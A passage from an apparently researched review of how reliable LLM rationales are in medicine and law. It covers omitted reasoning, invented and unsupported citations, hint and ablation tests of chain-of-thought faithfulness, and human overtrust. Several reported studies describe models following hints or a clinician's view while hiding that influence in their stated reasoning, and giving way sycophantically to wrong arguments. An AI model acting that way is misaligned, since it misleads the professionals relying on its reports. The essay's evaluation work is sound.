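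Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured omissions on a larger scale in *MedCaseReasoning*. They collected published case reports, in which doctors describe an unusual patient and how they reached the diagnosis. A language model turned each report into a question, an answer and a list of the doctors' reasons. The same model then checked how many of those reasons appeared in the written reasoning of the models being tested. On 897 test cases, DeepSeek-R1 did best, mentioning 64% of the doctors' reasons. It got the diagnosis right in 32% of cases with a single attempt, and in 48% at least once in ten attempts. The researchers scored the reasoning from a correct attempt whenever there was one, so the 64% may be an overestimate.

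The models typically left out a disease that the doctors had considered, or a sign that ruled out a common disease. In one report, the patient had adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness that can look like Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection. The doctors ruled out the infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and got worse when the fever spiked. A small medical model diagnosed the infection and did not mention this evidence.

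A model could repeat all of the doctors' reasons, add three false ones and still score 100% on this measure. Models that wrote more also covered more of the reasons (a correlation of 0.79), perhaps because of length alone. Doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, so their lists of reasons have probably been tidied up. Leaving out a reason does not always matter, because the others may be enough.

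*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) also found that models did worst at listing the alternatives. It tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case began with the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and moved on to tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. According to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when they had complete information, but failed on the differential more than 80% of the time.

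The 80% failure rate is less bad than it sounds, because the questions asked models to select every condition that applied, and an answer passed only if it included all the right ones and none of the wrong ones. If a model judged each of ten conditions correctly 85% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10) and fail the other 80%. Average accuracy over all the questions was between 81% and 90%.

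Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rate cannot establish this, because a model also failed if it added one unlikely disease to an otherwise perfect list. The researchers turned off web search and any optional reasoning mode, and they did not give doctors the same questions.

The gap between the stages still matters for rationales because, by the final stage, the case includes test results that point to one disease, and a model can name it without having properly weighed the others. If the model then explains which alternatives it ruled out, the explanation depends on weighing those alternatives, which is the part of the work it does worst. A reader who has just seen the model get the diagnosis right has little reason to doubt the explanation.

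Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could reject wrong answers when the right one was missing. In 68 medical exam questions, they replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In one question the correct option had been "Reassurance", so a model that had worked out that the patient needed only reassurance should have rejected the remaining options and chosen the new one.

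All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini (a small OpenAI reasoning model) from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so a model that chose one of the remaining options also argued for a diagnosis or treatment that a clinician had confirmed was wrong.

The researchers take the fall in accuracy as a sign that models match patterns where they should be reasoning. That may be part of the cause, but a more ordinary explanation is that "None of the other answers" is rarely the correct answer in an exam, so an unsure candidate may do better to pick the least bad specific option. Experienced medical students might do the same, but the experiment did not include any. The two reasoning models lost much less accuracy than the others, so newer models may well have less of this problem.

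### How often current models invent facts

There is fairly good evidence that recent models seldom make up medical facts in ordinary answers, and none of the results above shows that models often do. Afolabi and colleagues took 30 questions that members of the public had posted on an online medical forum and got an answer to each from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five physicians read all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them, and flagged any that contained invented facts. Of the 150 ratings each model received, Claude's included one flag (0.7%), and ChatGPT's and Gemini's included none.

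This is strong evidence against current models filling their advice with inventions. It also fits the near-perfect marks that physicians gave o1-preview's written reasoning in the study by Brodeur and colleagues. But the 150 ratings for each model cover only 30 answers, each read by five people. A model that invents something in 10% of its answers would still have about a 4% chance of producing 30 answers with no inventions. The result therefore rules out a high rate of invention, but not a rate of one answer in twenty.

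Physicians could also flag only what they noticed. An invented fact that sounded right would go unflagged unless somebody looked it up, and most of the physicians were still in specialist training. The questions were the kind that patients ask, which a model's training text covers well. A model is more likely to invent facts about something like the dose of a rarely used drug for a patient on dialysis.

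An audit in *BMJ Open* seems to point the other way. In February 2025, the researchers questioned five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Half of the answers were inaccurate and incomplete, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. However, *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation from AI, cautions that the audit used adversarial prompts, which limits what it can show about routine use. The two findings are also compatible, because an answer about a stem cell clinic can be badly incomplete without containing any invented facts.

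For common medical questions, the individual facts in a current model's rationale are probably true most of the time. The more likely problem is that the rationale omits a relevant consideration, and a professional who checks only the stated facts will miss that omission.

### Sources that do not exist

Citations ought to be easier to check than reasoning, because the reader can look them up. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and what they intend to do. A database search can answer the first, but somebody has to read the source to answer the second. The third takes some knowledge of the field, which the person asking for advice may not have.

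Models still invent sources when they have only their training data to draw on. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on 10 March 2026. They asked each model for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries, strokes and severe seizures. They told the models to use only their training data and not to make anything up. Two specialists then searched for all 300 references in PubMed and other databases.

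Eighty-five of the references (28%) did not exist. Grok-4 produced 50 of these among its 100 references, GPT-5.3 produced 27 and DeepSeek-V3 produced 8. Many of the real references contained errors, such as the wrong author or year. Of all the references, 55% were either nonexistent or inaccurate.

The rate of invented references varied widely by topic. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on high pressure inside the skull, but nine of its ten on the loss of blood flow that can follow a burst aneurysm. A doctor who checked the first list and found that every paper existed would have been misled about the second. With ten references per topic, some of this variation is due to chance, but hardly all of it.

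A missing identifier is a useful warning sign. Published papers usually have a DOI or a PubMed number, and the models left these out for 54% of the invented references, compared with 26% of the others. But almost half of the invented references did have an identifier, and in three cases the link worked, which would have reassured a reader who clicked on it.

Seifi and Seyfi used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots, reasoning that most clinicians do not adjust technical settings. But they also turned off web search, which most clinicians would not do. A chatbot that searches can copy a reference from a page it finds, so these figures probably overstate how often its users will encounter an invented paper. They apply better when a search fails or the model does not run one.

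Searching can still turn up invented references, because some have entered the published literature. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers published over three years, found them in peer-reviewed articles at an accelerating rate. A search tool could find an invented reference in the bibliography of a real journal article and pass it on. The same can happen in law, where lawyers have already filed briefs that cite invented cases.

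### Sources that do not say what the model claims

When a model searches for sources, the more common problem is that it cites a real source that does not support its claim. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with SourceCheckup, a system that uses language models to pair each statement in an answer with its cited sources and judge whether they support it. Doctors independently confirmed the results. The researchers ran SourceCheckup on seven models' answers to 800 medical questions, which gave 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

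Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and the sources sometimes contradicted the answer. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

The gap between the rate for statements and the rate for answers matters because vendors can advertise the statement rate, while users receive whole answers. If each statement in an answer is supported with probability *p*, independently of the others, then an answer with *n* statements is fully supported with probability *pⁿ*. The table shows how often an answer would contain at least one unsupported statement.

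| Statements supported | Answer with 5 statements | Answer with 10 statements | Answer with 20 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 95% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 90% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 70% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

If a tool's sources support 95% of its statements and errors occur independently, about four in ten of its ten-statement summaries will contain something the sources do not support. A doctor using the tool will not know which summaries these are.

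The figures for GPT-4o do not fit this formula. With 70% of statements supported, 83% of even quite short answers should contain an unsupported statement, but just under half did. The failures probably cluster, so some answers are fully supported and others have several bad citations. If half of the answers are fully supported and all answers are about the same length, roughly 60% of the statements in the other half must be unsupported.

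Clustering makes spot checks more useful. If a doctor picks one statement at random and finds that its source supports it, the chance that the whole answer is supported rises, on these rough numbers, from 50% to 71%. After three successful checks it is about 94%. If failures were spread evenly, three successful checks would raise the chance only from 35% to 48% for a ten-statement answer from a tool that is right about each statement 90% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested whether doctors could rely on spot checks in practice, and a single wrong dose in an otherwise well-sourced answer could still do harm.

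An unsupported statement can still be true. A model may state the correct dose of a drug but cite a page about the drug which does not mention the dose. The patient is no worse off, but a doctor who wants to check the dose has to find a source herself. If she trusts the citation without opening it, she has no more evidence than if the model had cited nothing.

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* tested models on a different task, assessing the risk of bias in medical research. About 64% of GPT-5's judgments had support in the documents. A substantial proportion lacked support even when the model reached the same decision as the human assessors. The much older GPT-3.5 did only modestly worse. This may mean that two generations of progress barely improved the models' use of evidence. It seems at least as likely that the paper's method misses some of the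 support, because it retrieves passages by matching words and could overlook support that is worded differently.

Legal research tools should be less prone to these failures, because they search a curated database of real judgments and statutes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal publishers, on just over 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was better than GPT-4 without a legal database but far worse than some of the marketing had promised. In one answer, the Thomson Reuters tool attributed a statement to the federal rules on bankruptcy procedure that those rules do not contain. The tools have changed since the tests in 2024, so the exact rates are out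 of date.

Human authors miscite sources too. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu and colleagues cite the picture-quiz experiment as showing that GPT-4 could reach the correct diagnosis "for incorrect reasons" in up to a third of cases. Jin and colleagues actually found flaws in about a third of the rationales for correct answers, usually in the description of the image. They did not show that the flawed part was the reason for the answer. The difference is small, and only someone who opened the original paper would notice it. A fair test of a model's citations would compare them with those in an ordinary textbook or a colleague's memo, which SourceCheckup did not do.

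### Sources that say it but are unreliable

A citation can pass both of these checks and still be a bad reason. In the legal tests, one of the LexisNexis tool's answers stated that courts judge restrictions on abortion by whether they place an "undue burden" on the woman. The case it cited, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, is real and sets out that standard, but the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A lawyer would probably notice this, because the 2022 decision was one of the most famous in decades, but she might not notice that a lesser-known case, such as a state court's ruling on commercial leases, had been overruled.

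In medicine, the source may be sound research that does not apply to the patient. For example, a trial of a blood thinner in people with healthy kidneys is not good evidence for someone on dialysis. *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends that tools show each source's study design, date, population and institutional authority. These details would help a doctor more than a link alone, because she could see the mismatch without reading the whole paper.

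The eye disease "bixonimania" is an extreme example. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it in 2024 and posted fake papers about it online to see whether language models would repeat it. Several chatbots went on to describe the disease as real. Someone who followed a link from a chatbot's answer to one of those papers would have found that the paper existed and said what the chatbot claimed. They would have had to read the paper sceptically, or look for the disease in a textbook, to discover that it was made up.

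## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer

Nobody can judge whether a rationale is faithful just by reading it, so researchers delete a reason the model gave, or add an influence that a faithful rationale would mention, and see whether the answer changes.

### Early tests

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models questions with a misleading cue, such as an answer attributed to an authority. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that the cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning.

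In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. They also planted mistakes in the reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four, so 7.2% of the population owned at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's working, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, so the written steps clearly affected its answer there. Lanham and colleagues caution that reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't change the answer, since a model could in principle describe accurately how it had already reached its conclusion.

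In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran hint tests on two reasoning models. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

### Deleting the stated reasons

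An ablation test leaves the model's reasoning alone and removes each cited reason from the case in turn. Bolla and colleagues turn the results into a causal faithfulness score:

CFS = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (concepts cited)

For the newborn with the heart defect, GPT-4o-mini's five concepts included DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, along with details from the chart. Removing the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome or the underactive glands changed the answer, so the score was 0.60 (3/5).

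Two of those three changes are puzzling because the case as printed does not mention DiGeorge syndrome or underactive parathyroids. Both are the model's own conclusions, so it is unclear what the researchers could have removed. The researchers also reworded the case three times, with instructions to keep every clinical detail, and the model switched to a different chromosome disorder on one of the three versions. Its answer could therefore change with nothing removed.

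Across six models and 150 medical licensing questions, the mean score was 0.233, so fewer than one in four of the cited concepts made a difference. The paper's tables average 0.25, which hardly affects the conclusion. This result would weaken the checking argument if the score measured only faithfulness, but the score can be too low or too high for unrelated reasons.

The score is too low when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a patient's heart tracing and blood test each show a heart attack. If either one is deleted, the other still supports the diagnosis, so the answer stays the same and a model that relied on both would score 0 out of 2. A good cardiologist would also score zero, and this becomes more likely as support for the diagnosis increases. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future tests delete several concepts at once.

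The score is too high when a model's answers vary between runs. The researchers asked each model every question ten times, and GPT-4o-mini gave its most common answer 92% of the time on average. A second answer would therefore match the first at most 92% of the time, so at least 8% of deletions would appear to change the answer even if the deleted text were irrelevant. The table shows the same calculation for all six models.

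| Model | Faithfulness score | Changes expected with nothing deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | at least 0.08 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.28 | at least 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.33 | at least 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.13 | at least 0.09 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.23 | at least 0.04 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.28 | at least 0.27 |

Chance could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score and most of MiniMax's. This assumes the models answered with the same degree of randomness in both experiments, which the paper does not specify.

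The score averaged 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones, a gap that Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. Unstable answers probably explain this gap too. A model that gets a question wrong is often unsure about it, and may change its answer whatever the researcher deletes. MedGemma scored 0.90 on the questions where its answers varied most, and it is hard to believe that nine in ten of its reasons were decisive there. Bolla and colleagues instead suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

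A control could separate the two explanations. The researcher would also delete passages of similar length that the model had not cited, and calculate

P(answer changes | cited text deleted) − P(answer changes | uncited text deleted).

A clearly positive difference would mean that the cited reasons mattered more than the rest of the case. Bolla and colleagues did not run this control.

They also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, and they warn that agreement between models may not be real corroboration. The overlap is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of five with one concept in common overlap by 1/9, or 11%. But when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%. It seems more likely that the measure treats related terms such as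 "cleft palate" and "facial anomalies" as unrelated than that models choose their reasons almost at random. The 8.8% is therefore little evidence that different models reason differently.

Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 licensing questions. Each model gave up to five steps of reasoning and quoted the words of the question that each step relied on. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time, which changed the answer for only 10% to 12% of the steps.

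Their printed example shows that deleting a phrase can leave its information elsewhere in the text. A six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and white blood cells containing trapped microbes, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned his hospital stays for bacterial infections. The model still had almost all the information, so an unchanged answer would not show that it had ignored the infections.

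Afolabi and colleagues also report that deleting steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, which they take as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. But the two rates are percentages of very different totals. ChatGPT-5 first got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Deletions spoiled the answer 5% of the time on the 92 and corrected it 31% of the time on the 8, or about 4.6 questions lost and 2.5 gained. Accuracy fell for all three models, by 2 to 8 percentage points. The correction rates rest on only 8, 14 and 11 questions, and a model that guesses wrong at first will sometimes guess right on a second try with nothing deleted. This experiment did not delete uncited text as a control either.

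Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that tests of this kind suit language models. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, and when a fact is missing, a model can rely on what it learned in training. Some models still judge whether a text is positive or negative after researchers delete every word that expresses a feeling. These objections make the low scores hard to interpret, but they do not provide the missing evidence that most stated reasons influenced the answer.

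### Adding a hint

Redundant evidence is less of a problem in a hint test, because the researcher adds the influence and can compare the answers with and without it. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the line named a wrong option, Claude chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their rationales. Claude mentioned it in 51 of 100 cases, but followed the hint as often in those cases as in the others.

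An automatic search for phrases such as "based on the hint" counted the mentions and may have missed subtler ones. Claude never mentioned a hint that was correct. Perhaps it tended to mention a hint only when the hint conflicted with its own working, which is when a reader would most need to know about it.

Following the hint may be reasonable. A line that states the correct answer looks like an answer key, and a student might well use one found on an exam paper. The problem is a rationale that doesn't mention the hint. Suppose a note in the silver-haired boy's chart names a different immune disorder, and the model adopts that diagnosis because of the note. If its rationale discusses only his infections, the doctor will check the infections when she should be asking who wrote the note and why.

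A less explicit cue had little effect. The researchers gave the models three solved questions in which the right answer was always B, then a question where B was wrong. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Turpin and colleagues had found that such patterns swayed older models. Newer models may be more robust, or these questions may have been too easy for the pattern to matter.

Young's experiment suggests that models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints that change their answers. Across six kinds of hint, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% among 12 openly released reasoning models. It averaged 53.9% for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

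A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may also omit it because they are shorter and leave out more of everything. Either way, a professional who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

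All these percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. Searching for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models as judges raised it to 82.6%. A stricter judge, which counted an acknowledgement only if the hint played a real part in the argument, gave 69.7%. For one model, two classifiers differed by more than 30 percentage points. A higher rate in a newer paper than in an older one therefore does not show that models have become more honest.

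Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it does say, because any short text leaves out most of what happens inside a model. They tested three small models. When the models switched to the hinted answer, their reasoning did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. But replacing that reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of their tests, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. In those cases, the reasoning contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

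They also generated many responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 responses in about 90% of cases. Generating more responses hardly increased mentions of hints that came from metadata or from black squares beside the answer. Zaman and Srivastava rightly distinguish an incomplete rationale from a false one, but the distinction matters little to a doctor who reads one response and needs the information it leaves out.

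### A clinician's opinion as the hint

Real prompts often contain a colleague's opinion, though they seldom contain answer keys. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model listed possible diagnoses and next steps, first from the case alone and then after reading a clinician's view. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis. After the models read an expert's view, the proportion of lists that shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

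When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models became 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it too. Some of that gain must be copying, because the models also became 5.4 points less likely on average to include the correct diagnosis when the clinician's list omitted it. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with its reasoning setting on high showed no drop. Expert raters considered some of the suggested next steps potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on high.

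GPT-5 with its reasoning turned off lost 10.4 points when given the clinician's misleading view. It recovered them when the researchers added a statement that she was not confident in her reasoning. Her apparent certainty had probably contributed to the loss, but it is unlikely to appear among a model's stated reasons for a diagnosis.

Lopez and colleagues measured how much the lists overlapped, which is more direct evidence of influence than of concealment. The danger is that a clinician will mistake her own diagnosis, repeated in what looks like an independent analysis, for a second opinion. In a further test, a simulated clinician argued against the model's chosen diagnosis. GPT-4o switched to the right diagnosis every time it had been wrong, but it also switched to a plausible wrong diagnosis 97% of the time when it had been right.

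Suppose a doctor is 60% sure of her diagnosis, argues for it, and GPT-4o agrees. On these figures, she should be about 61% sure. Agreement from a model that agreed with 90% of correct diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones should raise her confidence to 82%, though its rationale might look no better than GPT-4o's.

More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct. When it had been wrong, it accepted a correct argument 86% of the time without reasoning, but only 26% of the time with more reasoning.

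### Whether it matters if the reasons are good

If a model's recommendation is reliable, a doctor may not need to know how the model reached it. Doctors have often used treatments before anyone could explain how they worked. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not.

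On this view, a hospital should measure how often a system is right at a particular task and use it only for that task. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend the value of interpretability but note that some authors consider putting it first a "lethal prejudice".

The case for relying on accuracy is convincing for a system that only looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina, because a hospital can check its results on that one task. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that a doctor consults about both a swollen face and a dialysis dose, because a hospital is unlikely to have measured the model's accuracy on both.

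Some critics think explanations can make matters worse. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, say post hoc rationalisations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the system better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health, would use explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. Unlike a doctor deciding about one patient, an auditor can look for patterns across thousands of cases.

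These criticisms were aimed largely at older methods, such as highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. A language model's rationale is also an argument, which a doctor can assess without knowing where it came from. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using rationales this way. A model could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Their claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation seems too strict when the doctor has verified the stated facts and inferences herself.

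Faithful reasons are most valuable for predicting when a system will fail. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in its data because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. But using the ratings to decide who could safely go home would have endangered people with asthma. Suppose a language model had picked up the same pattern, but explained an asthma patient's low-risk rating by their normal oxygen level and steady pulse. A doctor could confirm both facts and still not know that asthma had lowered the rating.

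Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well models' explanations predict their behaviour. In one of their tasks, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient, who differed in at most two recorded features. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

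(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30. This test works better than deletion when evidence is redundant. If a model correctly explains that either of two findings would be enough for its answer, the explanation can be used to predict that the answer will not change when one of them is missing.

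Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The explanations therefore seem to contain some information about the model itself, beyond general knowledge of the subject.

This is the best evidence that rationales are at least partly faithful, but the benefit is modest. Even the most helpful explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, and language models made the predictions, so doctors might do better or worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five of the predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men unless it swerved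 into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

People misreport their reasons too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which people who feared snakes looked at slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when they saw the word "shock", which was followed by a real electric shock, but not when they saw snakes. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds and knew they were not heartbeats. But when asked directly, they did not report being less afraid.

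Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, without direct access to their own thinking. Such explanations are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Critics have disputed this, and a reanalysis of one of the original studies found clear evidence that people had some access to their own reasons. If Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, requiring perfectly faithful reasons would disqualify human consultants as well as models.

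A hospital can judge a consultant by her training and her patients' outcomes as well as her explanations, and her colleagues gradually learn what she tends to miss. A doctor who uses a general-purpose model seldom has a comparable record of how it performs on the kind of case in front of her. The developer may also replace the model before she has learned how it tends to behave.

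## Why practitioners believe a well-argued answer

A doctor who reads a fluent rationale for a diagnosis usually feels surer of it afterwards. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives how much surer she should be:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(fluent rationale | right answer) / P(fluent rationale | wrong answer)

A rationale should raise a practitioner's confidence in an answer only if it is more likely to accompany a right answer than a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on her kind of question, and writes a fluent rationale for 95% of its right answers and 93% of its wrong ones. Before she reads the rationale, the odds that the answer is right are 85 to 15, or 5.67. A fluent rationale multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.93, which gives 5.79, or a probability of 85.3%. Any confidence above that is unjustified.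 If she ends up 95% sure, she is treating the rationale as if the model wrote one for only 28% of its wrong answers.

A practitioner can justify more confidence in an answer by checking its argument. Suppose 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones pass her check of their stated facts and inferences. If an answer passes, her confidence that it is right should rise from 85% to 94%. But reading a good argument feels much like checking it, so she may become more confident without having checked anything.

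Lay readers can be almost unable to tell accurate medical answers from less accurate ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from an online medical service. Four physicians graded 56% of the answers as high accuracy and the rest as low. The researchers then showed a selection, mixed with doctors' replies, to 300 members of the public in three experiments. In the experiment that didn't disclose who wrote each answer, participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. At those rates, a lay reader's verdict of "valid" should raise the probability that an answer is high accuracy from 56% to 58%.

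Participants judged only 81% of the doctors' replies valid, but those replies were often hurried. One repeated the patient's question before answering it. GPT-3 is also a very old model. "Low accuracy" covered answers that the physicians had mostly marked "maybe", so some may have contained few errors.

### Length and fluency

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right, using only its explanation. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People reading the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

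The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. People treated length as evidence of accuracy and were more confident after reading longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% for the long version against 57% for the bare statement). They trusted an answer less when it began with the hedge "I am not sure".

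Most of these people could not have answered the questions themselves. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Experts have other evidence to go on, and the best test with them is evidence against length as a cause. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases. Some got a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, averaging 63 words. Others got a step-by-step argument three times as long. When the diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists with the long argument followed it 30% of the time, about as often as those with the brief output. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases with the long argument.

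### Agreement with the reader's own view

A doctor who already suspects pneumonia has little reason to go through the argument in a recommendation that begins with that diagnosis. In the same radiology experiment, readers of the step-by-step arguments followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the reasons were wrong and 90.8% of the time when the reasons were right. Perhaps they recognised the disease from the scan and ignored the text, as one would want an expert to do, but then they were not using the reasons to check the diagnosis.

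The pattern did not hold for the other formats. With the brief output, radiologists followed correct diagnoses 90% of the time when any explanation it included was sound and 81% of the time when it was not. Some radiologists may have read the reasons and trusted the diagnosis less when the reasons were bad, or the cases with bad reasons may have been harder.

Agreement can also raise confidence without a second look at the evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed the rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, they gave various reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, they mostly said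 they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. The paper calls this possible passive reassurance.

A doctor has reason to be somewhat more confident if a model independently gives the same answer, but not if the prompt included the doctor's opinion, as it did in the tests by Lopez and colleagues.

### A record of being right

People also trust a system because it has been right before, even when it gives no rationale. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment on this, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

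| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are startling, but they are measured against reading with correct suggestions rather than unaided reading, so they combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad. As Sánchez points out, the suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems that hospitals use, and no patient depended on the result.

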